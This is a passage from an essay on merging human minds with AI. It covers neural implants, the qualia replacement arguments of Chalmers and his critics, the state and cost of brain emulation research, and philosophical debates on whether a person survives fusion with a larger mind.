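Serruya has long been interested in more than repair. In *As we may think and be* (2015), he argued that the brain's limited attention would constrain a direct link to a computer, and proposed adding pieces of living tissue the size of a mouse's brain. Each would handle routine computer chores with a little awareness of its own and alert the person when something needed more thought. The 2026 paper raises the possibility of connecting the inner layers of a language model to the fusiform gyrus, a brain region that arranges categories of things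 in an orderly map. This would be closer to a merger than typing a question, but it is even more speculative than the rest of the proposal. When Serruya's team asked Dr. G. whether he would like superhuman abilities, he cheerfully said yes.

### Replacing a healthy brain

If a module could take over from tissue that a stroke had destroyed, surgeons might one day replace healthy tissue in the same way, until none of the original brain was left. The roboticist Hans Moravec described such an operation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. While the patient is awake, a robot surgeon scans a thin layer at the surface of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to let the program temporarily take over from the layer. If pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the layer and moves on to the next one. At the end, the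 skull is empty and the whole mind is running on a computer.

David Chalmers, who co-wrote the extended mind paper, used a similar procedure to argue that a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious. His 1995 paper *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* imagines replacing neurons with chips. Qualia are what experiences are like for the person who has them, such as the redness of red. The fading qualia argument runs as follows:

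1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain would have no experiences at all.
2. Replace the person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes.
3. The person has experiences at the start and none at the end, so the experiences must either vanish at a single replacement or fade away gradually.
4. It is hard to believe that one neuron among 86 billion could make the difference between full experience and none.
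5. If the experiences fade, then at some stage the person sees only a faint pink where they used to see bright red. They still sincerely report bright red, because nothing in the way they think or speak has changed.
6. This person is conscious and rational, and nothing in their brain is malfunctioning, yet they are wrong about almost everything they experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible.
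7. So the silicon copy would probably have experiences.

The copy might still have different experiences from the original, such as seeing blue where the original sees red. The dancing qualia argument is meant to rule this out:

1. Suppose that the copy would see blue where the original sees red.
2. Then two stages of the replacement must have noticeably different experiences, although only a small part of the brain, say a tenth, changes from neurons to chips between them.
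3. Install the chips for that tenth next to the neurons, with a switch that puts either the chips or the neurons in control.
4. Flipping the switch changes the person's experience from red to blue or back. But the chips do exactly what the neurons do, so the person cannot report the change or act on it.
5. Chalmers thinks it absurd that someone's experiences could dance back and forth in front of them without their noticing.
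6. So the copy would probably have the same experiences as the original.

People can be wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. However, these patients have damaged brains, and tests reveal what they have lost. In Chalmers's cases the system works perfectly, and no behavioural test could reveal anything missing.

### Objections from biology and physics

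In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle described how replacing a brain with silicon might go terribly wrong. In one version, the patient is going blind and wants to say so, but hears their own voice report seeing a red object. Searle held that brains cause consciousness through their particular biological powers, and that we could learn only from evidence whether silicon has the same powers. Chalmers objects that the patient would have to start having new, horrified thoughts without any change in how the system worked.

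Searle also argued that simulating something does not produce it, since a simulated storm makes nobody wet. But a simulated calculation is still a calculation, and philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is more like a storm or a calculation. Searle's objection is stronger against emulating a brain on an ordinary computer than against physically replacing neurons with chips.

Susan Schneider's *Artificial You* (2019) questions whether anyone could make the chips that Chalmers's argument requires. The argument assumes perfect substitutes, so it may have little bearing on the devices engineers can build. Schneider proposes a chip test, in which doctors use a chip to replace a part of the brain that supports consciousness, then ask whether the person has lost any experience. A reported loss would be good evidence against the chip, but a report of no loss would be less informative,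 because a perfect substitute would produce the same report whether or not the experience was still there.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks a perfect substitute for a neuron might have to be alive, because when a neuron fires depends partly on how it uses energy, repairs itself and reacts to the chemistry around it. Christof Koch objects on the basis of integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects within a system. On this theory, chips connected like neurons might be conscious, but an ordinary computer running a perfect emulation would have almost no consciousness. Koch therefore has to accept that experience could change or vanish without the person being able to notice, which Chalmers finds absurd.

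Most of the specialists in one survey are more optimistic. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people with relevant expertise how likely it is that a computer system could, in principle, have subjective experience, and the median answer was 90%. Participants thought brain simulations were the type of system most likely to be capable of it. Caviola and Saad warn that the survey probably overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously.

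Chalmers's arguments are persuasive if the substitutes are perfect, but perfect substitutes would leave a person's abilities and limitations unchanged, so the arguments are much less useful to someone who wants to catch up with AI. They depend on the person's thinking staying exactly the same, whereas an upgrade is supposed to change it. If a new chip made someone think differently, a change in their experience would no longer be surprising, and they might well notice it.

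### How to turn a brain into a program

Moravec's surgeon copies a living brain, but the methods researchers are developing require a dead one. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, an emulation has to produce the right outputs through the same internal processes as the brain, while a simulation only has to produce the right outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate their style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

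The first stage is to scan the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a polymer to swell the tissue to up to 20 times its normal size, so that light microscopes can pick out its connections. It also lets technicians label particular molecules. A human brain is up to about 1.4 million cubic millimetres, so a scan at a resolution of 10 nanometres would contain 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> points, or 1.4 billion terabytes at one byte per point.

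Next, software reconstructs the wiring by tracing each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Mapping a worm's nervous system cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, compared with about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

The third stage is to model how each neuron responds to its inputs. A wiring map is not enough for this, because similar-looking synapses can behave differently and many different settings can produce the same overall activity. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how pieces of living tissue respond to stimulation and drugs, then scanning the same pieces with their molecules labelled. A machine-learning system could use the paired measurements and scans to learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

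This would be especially useful for human brains, because the trained system would need only the scan, and nobody has a realistic way to record all the neurons in a human brain. But researchers do not yet have the paired data, which would probably have to cover hundreds of types of synapse. Kording and colleagues suggest trying the retina first, because its inputs and outputs are unusually well understood, and they accept that their programme fails if the method does not work there.

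Finally, a computer has to run the model. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, web edition) estimates that a human emulation would need about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second and one to three petabytes of memory. That is 10,000 times the computing power that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match the brain. Carlsmith was estimating the computing power needed to match the brain's performance with the right software, while an emulation has to imitate the brain neuron by neuron, including any inefficiency. Moving data between chips is now a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic.

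### Worm, fly, mouse and human

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Example of a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All | About 150 | 136 neurons controlling a crawling body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Tens of thousands | 127,400 simplified neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% | About 1 million | 52,000 detailed neurons from the visual cortex |
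| Human | 86 billion | About 0.00007% | Hundreds | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

Researchers still cannot emulate the worm, even though they published its wiring in 1986. When researchers activated its neurons one by one, the signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because some chemical messages travel outside the synapses. The worm also bends so much when it crawls that its neurons are hard to track. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on emulating the worm, concludes that a wiring diagram alone is not enough.

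Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from the fly's wiring and adjusted only one setting, the overall strength of the synapses. In experiments on feeding and grooming, 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct. It achieved this even though it left out most chemical signalling and its neurons were all silent until stimulated, so wiring seems to carry a great deal of information, even if not enough to emulate a brain.

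In March 2026 the head of the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and looking for food beside a display of flickering neurons. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to an existing model of a fly's body, which could already walk and groom. The brain model only sent commands such as "go forward" through a few neurons that Eon had picked by hand. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty and eat when it found sugar would have produced much the same video. Eon acknowledged many of these limits in a blog post, but far fewer people saw the post than the video.

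The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that even random signals could look like fly behaviour after passing through such a body. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, wants researchers to check whether activity inside the model matches activity in a real fly, including when the fly is doing nothing. It also asks whether an upload contains the memories of one individual. This question matters even more for people, because a model of a typical human brain would not emulate any particular person.

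Readers of the post about Eon disagreed over how accurate an emulation has to be. One pointed out that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off numbers, and suggested that brains, which must work in noisy conditions, may be at least as robust. Another replied that a tiny dose of LSD can transform the whole mind. Small random errors may cancel out, but an error that affects every synapse in the same way does not. The first reader answered that researchers could catch such an error by comparing the model with a small sample of living neurons, which is close to what Kording and colleagues want to do.

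The main question about mapping a mouse brain is how much it would cost. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200 million to $300 million for imaging the brain and another $7 billion to $21 billion for correcting the reconstruction, or between $100 and $300 per neuron. Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, thinks that expansion microscopy, coloured protein labels and better tracing software could now do the job in about five years for $100 million, or roughly $1.40 per neuron. The McGovern Institute estimates 10 to 15 years.

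At $1.40 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion. To do it for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to just over a cent per neuron. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimetre. It contains some 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of them in the original release.

A team at Fudan University in China has already run a model with as many neurons as a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, simulating one second of brain activity took up to 120 seconds, and the team inferred the wiring from one researcher's MRI scan, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. Computers can therefore handle the number of neurons, but the model is far from an emulation of that researcher.

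Schons expects the first human emulation within a few decades and thinks that many people alive today will see it. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an Allen Institute article about the same report, also puts it a few decades away. Fewer than 500 people worked directly on emulation in 2025, by the report's estimate, so more money or help from AI could speed up progress. But more capable AI will very probably come first, and if it does, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about pace also applies to emulation.

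### What an emulated person would gain

An emulated brain would not have to fit inside a skull, and engineers could give it more memory or run it on faster machines. It would also need no implant, because software could read or change any simulated neuron without surgery, scarring or electrodes that drift out of place. Emulation would therefore remove the physical half of the interface premise, which is the limit on what a link can carry.

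An emulated brain would still be limited in what it could use from an AI, because the AI's internal states would be as foreign to it as to a living brain. But researchers would find it much easier to learn how to translate between the two, because they could save the emulation, try a connection, observe its effect on every neuron and restore the saved version if it failed. Surgeons cannot do this with a patient. If emulations are conscious, though, each failed attempt might cause a person distress, so these experiments could be very cruel.

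Emulation could also solve much of the problem of slow neurons. At 1,000 times normal speed, a year of thought would take less than nine hours. A person who conveys ten bits per second would convey 10,000, but only to a listener who could keep up. Reaching that speed would be a huge engineering task in itself, since the Fudan model would have to run about 120,000 times faster.

The extra speed would make a large difference under Amdahl's law. The hybrid that left 1% of its steps to an ordinary human was only 99 times faster than a person, although its AI was 10,000 times faster. If an emulation does that 1% at 1,000 times human speed, the hybrid's advantage becomes

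1 / (0.01/1,000 + 0.99/10,000) ≈ 9,170.

It would run at 92% of the AI's speed instead of 1%. The AI's owner would then have little reason to drop the human part for being slow, but might still drop it for making worse decisions.

Some things would not get faster, so an experiment that took a day would feel like almost three years to the emulation. An emulated person would also need a body, or at least a convincing substitute for the signals a body sends to the brain. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscience researcher at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that she would not consider herself meaningfully alive as thoughts on a computer, because "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts."

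### Faster thinking and better thinking

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a mind that does what a human mind can do, but much faster, from one that is at least as fast and vastly smarter. A sped-up emulation would be the first kind. Bostrom suggests that at 10,000 times human speed it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, though the same person could have written that thesis at normal speed, given enough time.

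The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a similar point in 1993. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. If AI is to people roughly what people are to dogs, making people faster will not close the capability gap.

However, speed would help a person much more than a dog, because people can build on what they have already worked out in a way that dogs cannot. Mathematics has advanced enormously since Newton without any noticeable change in the human brain, because people write down their results and start from one another's. At 1,000 times normal speed, three centuries of thought would take less than four months. One emulation would not repeat the work of everyone who lived in those centuries, but it could be copied, and a few thousand copies with different interests might get surprisingly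 far.

It would help less with ideas that have to be grasped all at once. People can hold only a handful of items in mind at a time, and an emulation would have the same limit. A mind built like a human's might therefore never understand some of an AI's ideas, however long it studied them.

To think better, an emulated person would need a different brain. Engineers might enlarge its working memory, add more cortex, or give it what Serruya's 2015 paper calls "search organs", which would let the person sense the contents of a database as directly as people see. More neurons alone would not be enough. An elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a person, but most of them are in the cerebellum. Serruya suspects that extra cortex would help little without matching additions to the deeper structures that work with it. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could test it on an emulation.

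Redesigning a brain also requires knowledge that copying one does not. With a good enough scan and model, engineers could run an emulation without understanding how it thinks, just as someone can copy a book in a language they cannot read. Bostrom expects faster minds to help with redesign, since they could spend what felt like centuries on the research. An AI might do the same research sooner, with the advantage of working on a mind that was software from the start.

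Engineers could instead leave the emulated brain unchanged and connect it to a more capable AI. This would be easier than connecting a living brain, and the person could take part in the AI's thinking at roughly the AI's speed. But the person's advice might still be useless to the AI, even if it came quickly. Thoroughly redesigning the emulated brain would avoid that problem by making the person more capable, but it would also make it less clear that the result was still the same person.

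## Fusion with a larger mind: whether the person survives

Engineers could restore a saved emulation if a redesign went wrong, but they would first have to decide what counts as going wrong. The redesigned mind might be happier and far more capable than the person who agreed to the procedure, but be somebody else. No brain scan can show whether the original person has survived, so philosophers have relied on imaginary cases.

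### Parfit's fusion case

In *Personal Identity* (1971), the philosopher Derek Parfit starts with a person who divides. A surgeon puts each half of the person's brain into a new body, and both resulting people have the original's character and seem to remember the original's life. People have survived with half a brain, so the person would presumably survive if the surgeon transplanted one half and destroyed the other. It would be strange if the person died because the other half was successfully transplanted too. Yet one person cannot be identical to two different people. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is the psychological relation between the original and each of the later people, not identity.

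In fusion, the reverse case, two people fall unconscious, their bodies grow into one, and one person wakes up who seems to remember both lives. No memories have to be lost, but their characters may conflict. Parfit likes the architect Palladio and intends to visit Venice, while his partner likes the painter Giotto and intends to visit Padua. The new person can have both tastes and make both trips. But Parfit hates red hair and votes Labour, while his partner loves red hair and votes Conservative. If these attitudes are equally strong, they cancel out, leaving a floating voter with no opinion about red hair. If one is stronger, it survives in a weaker form.

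Parfit thinks fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly death. Many people welcome treatments that change their character, and he writes that only "the very self-satisfied" would regard such changes as death. People could also choose a partner for fusion as carefully as they choose a spouse, perhaps after a "trial fusion". He thinks the case shows that survival can be a matter of degree. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) later admitted that fusion "raises many doubts" and that he had considered it only briefly.

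### When one partner is much larger

Parfit imagines a fusion of equals, but a person might instead fuse with an AI whose preferences are a hundred times as strong. If the person's love of red hair has a strength of 5 and the AI's dislike of it has a strength of 500, simple subtraction leaves a dislike of 495, so the person's preference disappears and the AI's hardly changes. The person's memories would be more likely to survive, because a very large mind would have room for all of them. An unequal fusion might therefore preserve nearly all of a person's memories but very few of their preferences.

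Whether a person survives a merger depends on how much of them is left, however large the resulting mind is. The dilution argument instead considers their share of the total computing. Someone whose memories, plans and character all continued inside a mind a million times larger would have lost nothing, but they would have lost almost everything if only a few of their memories continued, even in a mind just twice their size.

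Parfit's reassurances are weaker when the partners are unequal. A spouse who regrets a marriage can leave it, but after a trial fusion the combined mind would decide whether to separate. If the AI's preferences dominated that mind, the decision would mostly be the AI's.

### Theories of what a person is

Whether anyone survives a merger depends partly on what a person is. The philosopher Eric Olson argues in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that people are material things, most likely biological organisms. An organism can replace all its matter bit by bit, but not all at once, and it can't be transmitted as information. Scanning someone's brain leaves the organism where it was, so on his view a person in a computer who has the same memories is somebody else.

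Psychological theories hold that a person survives through continuing memories, intentions and character. In 1785 Thomas Reid raised a problem for the simplest version, which relies on memory alone. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy flag as a young officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, but the general remembers only capturing the flag. The memory theory implies that the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but also that the boy is not the general, which is a contradiction. Theories based on psychological continuity avoid this by requiring only an overlapping chain of psychological connections, which links the general to the boy through the officer.

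Copies are a harder problem, because two copies of someone would both be continuous with the original, but they could not both be that person. The usual solution is to say that a person survives only if the chain of continuity does not branch. Olson objects that someone whose brain had been harmlessly scanned would then stop existing as soon as anybody ran the copy, and that this could happen without anyone noticing. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, replies that uploading raises no worse problems of identity than moving a person into another body, a case that philosophers have discussed for decades. Olson would not accept this reply, because he thinks that transferring information cannot move a person into another body either.

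Some philosophers, such as Richard Swinburne, think that a person is, or has, an immaterial soul (Turner and Schneider, 2020, *Could You Merge With AI?*). On this theory, a person survives a merger if their soul stays with the resulting being, but nobody knows how to check whether it has.

Parfit thinks a copy can give people what matters in survival even if it is not them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines that he has a fatal heart condition and a healthy replica who will live for another forty years. He argues that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. He admits that this is hard to believe, and adds that it also means ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated.

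The table applies these theories to four ways of joining a larger mind.

| Theory | Implant | Copy | Slow growth | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are organisms | Survives | Somebody else | Survives as long as the organism lives | Survives only if the organism does, whatever happens to its mind |
| Psychological continuity | Survives if memories and character continue | Survives if the chain does not branch | Survives, because the chain never breaks | Doubtful after a full blend, which would also continue the larger mind |
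| Soul | Survives if the soul stays | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Parfit | About as good as ordinary survival | About as good as ordinary survival | Fades by degrees | Depends on how much of the person's psychology remains |

On the organism theory, a person survives as long as the same animal stays alive, even if an implant overwrites all their memories and values. Few people who hope to merge with an AI would be satisfied with survival of that kind.

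Absorption is a problem for psychological continuity theories because chains of psychological connection can merge as well as branch. One later mind cannot be identical to two earlier ones, and if one was vastly larger, it is natural to say that the larger mind carried on and learned something. David Lewis proposed a different way of counting people, which Uzquiano explains in *Survival and Identity*. On Lewis's account, when a person appears to divide into two, there were two people all along, who shared their early life. By the same reasoning, a person and an AI that fuse remain two, like roads that join and continue under both numbers. The person then survives, but shares every later thought with the AI.

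### Fifty small steps

Parfit distinguishes psychological continuity from connectedness, which consists of direct links to an earlier self, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a trait. He imagines beings who reproduce by dividing and whose memories fade as ours do. A distant descendant would be continuous with the first of them but might have no direct link to it. He thinks connectedness matters more than continuity.

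The difference matters for anyone who plans to merge gradually. Suppose that a person upgrades in steps, and that each step preserves 95% of the remaining direct links to the person who started. After 50 steps the share left is

0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.077, or about 8%.

The chain never breaks, because each stage is almost the same as the one before, but more than half of the original links are gone by step 14.

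| Links kept at each step | After 14 steps | After 50 steps | After 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87% | 61% | 45% |
| 95% | 49% | 8% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 23% | 0.5% | 0.02% |

Going from a brain to de Garis's hand-held machine would take roughly 80 steps, each a doubling. For half of the links to survive, each doubling would have to preserve about 99.1% of those remaining. Nobody knows how many links a doubling would break. It might break none if engineers could add abilities without disturbing what was already there. The calculation also assumes that every link is equally at risk. If the person could protect the 30% they cared about most, about 35% of all links would remain after 50 steps at a 95% preservation rate for the others.

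Going more slowly does not by itself preserve more of the original person. Splitting each 95% step into two that keep about 97.5% gives 100 steps and the same 8% at the end. The gradual change that the LessWrong essay relies on preserves only the chain linking each stage to the next, though it also gives the person more chances to stop.

A three-year-old who kept 88% of these links each year would also have about 8% left at 23, yet adults do not usually mourn the toddlers they were. The rate is invented, but most people remember very little from age three and want almost none of the same things. If growing up is not a kind of death, then a person can lose most of their direct links and survive.

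But a child's new traits come mostly from the child's own experience, whereas someone who joined an AI might take on many traits the AI already had. An adult may also have long-term commitments to lose, such as a marriage or a half-written book, while a toddler has few.

### Schneider's warning about suicide

Susan Schneider thinks the logic of merging to survive is twisted. Her book *Artificial You* opens in 2045 at a shop called the Center for Mind Design. The shop's products include "Hive Mind", which lets customers experience the private thoughts of people they love (Library of Congress, 2025). Turner and Schneider describe another, "Merge", which transfers all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

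Her argument against buying it goes back to Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*:

1. A radical enhancement is good for you only if you are still there to enjoy it.
2. You have some essential properties, which are those you cannot lose without ceasing to exist.
3. To give one of them up knowingly would be "tantamount to suicide".
4. Nobody has established which properties are essential, and a radical enhancement might remove one.
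5. So people who want to enhance themselves radically may be choosing to end their lives.

A customer who did not know the danger would still die, but the death would be more like a fatal accident than a suicide.

Schneider argues mainly against the belief, which she attributes to Kurzweil and Bostrom, that a person is a pattern of information. In a book excerpt published in Nautilus, she discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan pays to have his mind moved into an android because he has an inoperable brain condition. He gets out of the scanner and realises he is still the dying man. The android has his pattern, but they are two people, so having the same pattern is not enough to make someone Jake.

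That is persuasive about copying, but Merge works gradually. In a 2008 paper, Schneider tries to extend the point with a patient whose doctor replaces 1% of their neurons at each visit. At the end the patient has no original neurons, like a copy, and it seems absurd that any particular percentage could mark the moment of death. Schneider concludes that something is deeply wrong with the pattern theory. But anyone who thinks the patient is alive at 1% and dead at 100% has the same trouble, whatever their theory. Parfit discusses a similar range of cases and thinks there is no such moment in the middle. He compares looking for one to asking whether a club that stopped meeting and started again years later, with the same name and rules, is the same club.

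Turner and Schneider make a more cautious case that does not depend on any one theory. Philosophers have disagreed about personal identity for centuries, and it is hard to imagine a test of whether the person has survived, since a perfect copy would sincerely claim to be the original. Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" and want regulators to require sellers to tell customers about the controversy, much as clinics offer counselling before a genetic test.

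A customer who gave a 30% chance to the theories on which Merge is fatal would be considering an operation with a 30% risk of death. That is a good reason for a healthy person to refuse, but a much weaker one for somebody about to die anyway. This reasoning depends on identity being what matters, and if Parfit is right that it isn't, a customer could lose their identity and keep everything worth caring about.

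*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that advocates of uploads and brain prostheses rely on two conflicting views. They want to become posthuman because they care about their own future, which makes sense only on the ordinary view that personal survival matters. But they think the technology would preserve them because they regard a person as a pattern, which requires a view like Parfit's. The dilemma is serious for people who want to merge with AI to live longer. It matters less for someone who mainly wants the resulting mind to look after their children or finish their work, because a good enough successor could do both.

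### Agar and the later self

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher in New Zealand, opposes what he calls radical enhancement. In *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), he defines it as raising human abilities to levels that "greatly exceed what is currently possible". He accepts more moderate improvements.

Agar argues that radical enhancement could threaten identity and that people would be wise to avoid the risk. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, sets out the argument. Brains store outlines of the past rather than full recordings, and fill them in using background knowledge and a sense of what is important. Agar thinks this may be why Ronald Reagan, who had Alzheimer's disease, reportedly forgot that he had been president. Reagan may have kept the outlines but lost the knowledge he needed to fill them in.

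Someone with far greater abilities might also lose touch with their past because it no longer seemed worth recalling. Danaher gives the example of his own 120-kilometre bike ride, which was an achievement for him but would be easy for an enhanced successor. Agar's example is Anaplian, a character in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*, who leaves a backward society, acquires extraordinary powers and cares less and less about who she used to be.

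Danaher compares the choice to a game against one's future self. A person who starts smoking will later want to smoke, so their later self will act against their present wishes. Similarly, an enhanced self might not care about protecting what the present self values, and the present self has only one chance to prevent this.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Agar's later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, objects that this psychology is speculative and that enhancement might just as well strengthen memory. That is a fair answer to the worry about forgetting, but not to the worry about values, because a person could perfectly remember loving something and no longer love it. According to the review, Agar's own illustration is the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take people over and leave their memories intact but replace their values. The reviewer replies that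 Romans who feared Christianity and Americans who defended segregation also thought that change would destroy their values. Some changes of values are improvements, but knowing this does not help anyone tell in advance whether a merger would bring one.

Agar's argument assumes that personal identity is psychological. Danaher thinks it would probably work at least as well if people were organisms, since an upload would leave the organism behind. But if people are organisms, they would survive an implant or a drug, because the animal goes on living with its new values. Agar could still object that they would live on and betray everything they now care about, which is a good reason to hesitate whichever theory of identity is right.

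### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, agrees that some transformations would be fatal. In his example, an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, might admit that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life, but he could not become Haydn without losing his memories, goals, skills and whole personality. Bostrom argues that becoming posthuman is different because people could gain new abilities and keep their other traits.

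He thinks identity would be safest if the change added abilities without removing any, happened slowly, and left people free to use their old abilities occasionally. It would also help if they chose each step freely and competently, kept their memories and many of their relationships and basic desires, and could fit the change into the story they tell about their lives. He does not think every condition is essential, because nobody demands as much of emigration or religious conversion.

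Bostrom mainly compares becoming posthuman to growing up. If the standard for remaining the same person is generous, people remain the same person through childhood and could do so through becoming posthuman. If the standard is so strict that becoming posthuman would disrupt their identity, then growing up disrupted it too, and nobody regards that as a misfortune.

The comparison with growing up fails under one strict standard, that a person survives only by remaining the same organism. A child remains the same organism into adulthood, but uploading doesn't preserve the organism. Bostrom's reply therefore works much better for a living person who improves gradually than for someone who is uploaded.

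Bostrom's conditions also become harder to meet as the change goes on. In the example with 95% steps, the person who approves step 31 has only about 21% of the original links. That person may choose freely and competently, but is increasingly choosing for somebody the original would hardly recognise. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman could be bad for a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who does not want him to change. He thinks most commitments would survive, and that greater abilities could often help people fulfil them. A merger is riskier than the growth he describes, because an AI partner might bring commitments of its own.

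### Stored, running or blended

In the least promising form of absorption, the larger mind only stores data about the person. It might consult a perfect scan of their brain like a book, but nobody would be having the person's thoughts. At best, the person could start again if somebody ran the scan.

Even then, it is unclear whether the person who woke up would be the original. Olson imagines two societies of admirers with the same scan of the philosopher Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants only a replica, so that it can ask hard questions without making the real Wittgenstein suffer. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself, to attract visitors. Both would have to do the same thing with the scan, so nothing could make one result Wittgenstein and the other a replica. Parfit would presumably say that the difference does not matter.

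The larger mind might instead keep the person as a part with their own experiences. The part could be an emulation or a living brain, and it might share some sensations with the whole, as the Hogan twins seem to with each other, while keeping its own point of view. On any theory that allows a person to survive in that form, this outcome looks most like survival. It counts as a merger only if the part's thinking affects what the whole does. The person also has the most to fear in this case, because they can suffer, while someone who survives only as stored data cannot. Torres, in Truthdig, imagines rulers who torture a digital person forever, which is possible because software does not age.

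In the last case the person's memories and values blend into those of the larger mind, as in Parfit's fusion. Parfit calls the resulting memories "q-memories". A q-memory feels like a memory and comes from a real experience in the usual way, but the experience may have been somebody else's. People who had q-memories would think "someone, probably I, did that". A mind that had absorbed a million people would remember a million first days at school and have no reason to regard any of them as especially its own. If the narrative theory that Turner and Schneider discuss is right, and people continue through an account they give of their own lives, those accounts would become the larger mind's accounts of other people's lives.

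If a million people joined on equal terms, the values they had in common would survive best. Nearly all of them would dislike pain, so that attitude would last. Opposing political loyalties would mostly cancel out. A harmless taste, such as Parfit's for Palladio, could last as one among a great many. Blending would therefore tend to lose the convictions that set people against each other, which are often the ones they care about most.

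### What would keep the part from being edited away

De Garis's hand-held machine would have ample room for an emulation of everyone alive, so a mind with even a slight reason to keep a person could do so. Competition could still remove that reason. If larger minds competed for small advantages, those that deleted their idle parts might do slightly better each time. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes futures in which unrestrained evolution produces ever more complex intelligence but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. Bostrom argues that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

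The larger mind's kindness could also endanger the person it had absorbed. If the person was lonely or frightened, the larger mind might find it easier to remove the feeling than its cause. Each edit might be small and well meant, but if each kept 95% of the person, fifty edits would leave about 8%. The person could not be relied on to object, because an edit can also remove the wish to object.

Agar worries that beings with much greater mental powers might have a higher moral status than people, and might then sacrifice people for important goals, as people sacrifice animals in medical research. The Notre Dame review replies that beings with better moral judgement might treat people more gently than people treat animals. Either could happen, and a person would have to join the larger mind before finding out which.

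People could try to restrict the larger mind before joining it. They might keep a copy of themselves outside it, run their part on separate hardware, or require an independent court to approve any edit. These protections would work as long as someone outside was strong enough to enforce them. Otherwise the person would depend on the larger mind's goodwill, and a mind with that much goodwill could probably be trusted to leave them alone if they never joined.

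### If everyone merged

Torres argues that a successful merger would be human extinction. This objection depends on counting uploaded people as a new species, which Torres does in The Nation partly because they would have no bodies and would never age. Altman presents the merge as a way for humanity to survive, but Torres replies in Truthdig that it would bring about the extinction it is meant to prevent.

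How bad this would be depends on whether the individuals survive. If Olson is right, uploading everyone and destroying their bodies would kill eight billion people and leave copies behind, which would be extinction in the worst sense. If people can survive as uploads, the species would end without anyone dying, which Bostrom would not regard as a loss in itself. He argues that being human gives people reasons to do what is good for humans, such as sleeping, but only while they remain human.

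The objection does not apply to people with brain implants, who would still be *Homo sapiens* and could still have *Homo sapiens* children. It applies most strongly to the hive mind that Torres expects uploads to form. Even if the hive mind preserved each person's memories, eight billion points of view would have become one, and no separate person would remain to disagree.

Torres also doubts that everyone would be offered the chance to merge, or would want to. The billionaires who own the computers would have little reason to share them, and Torres thinks most people would not choose to become a disembodied brain. Merging all of humanity would then require force, and merging only a few people would leave the rest living alongside minds far more powerful than their own. Both problems would remain even if everyone who merged survived.
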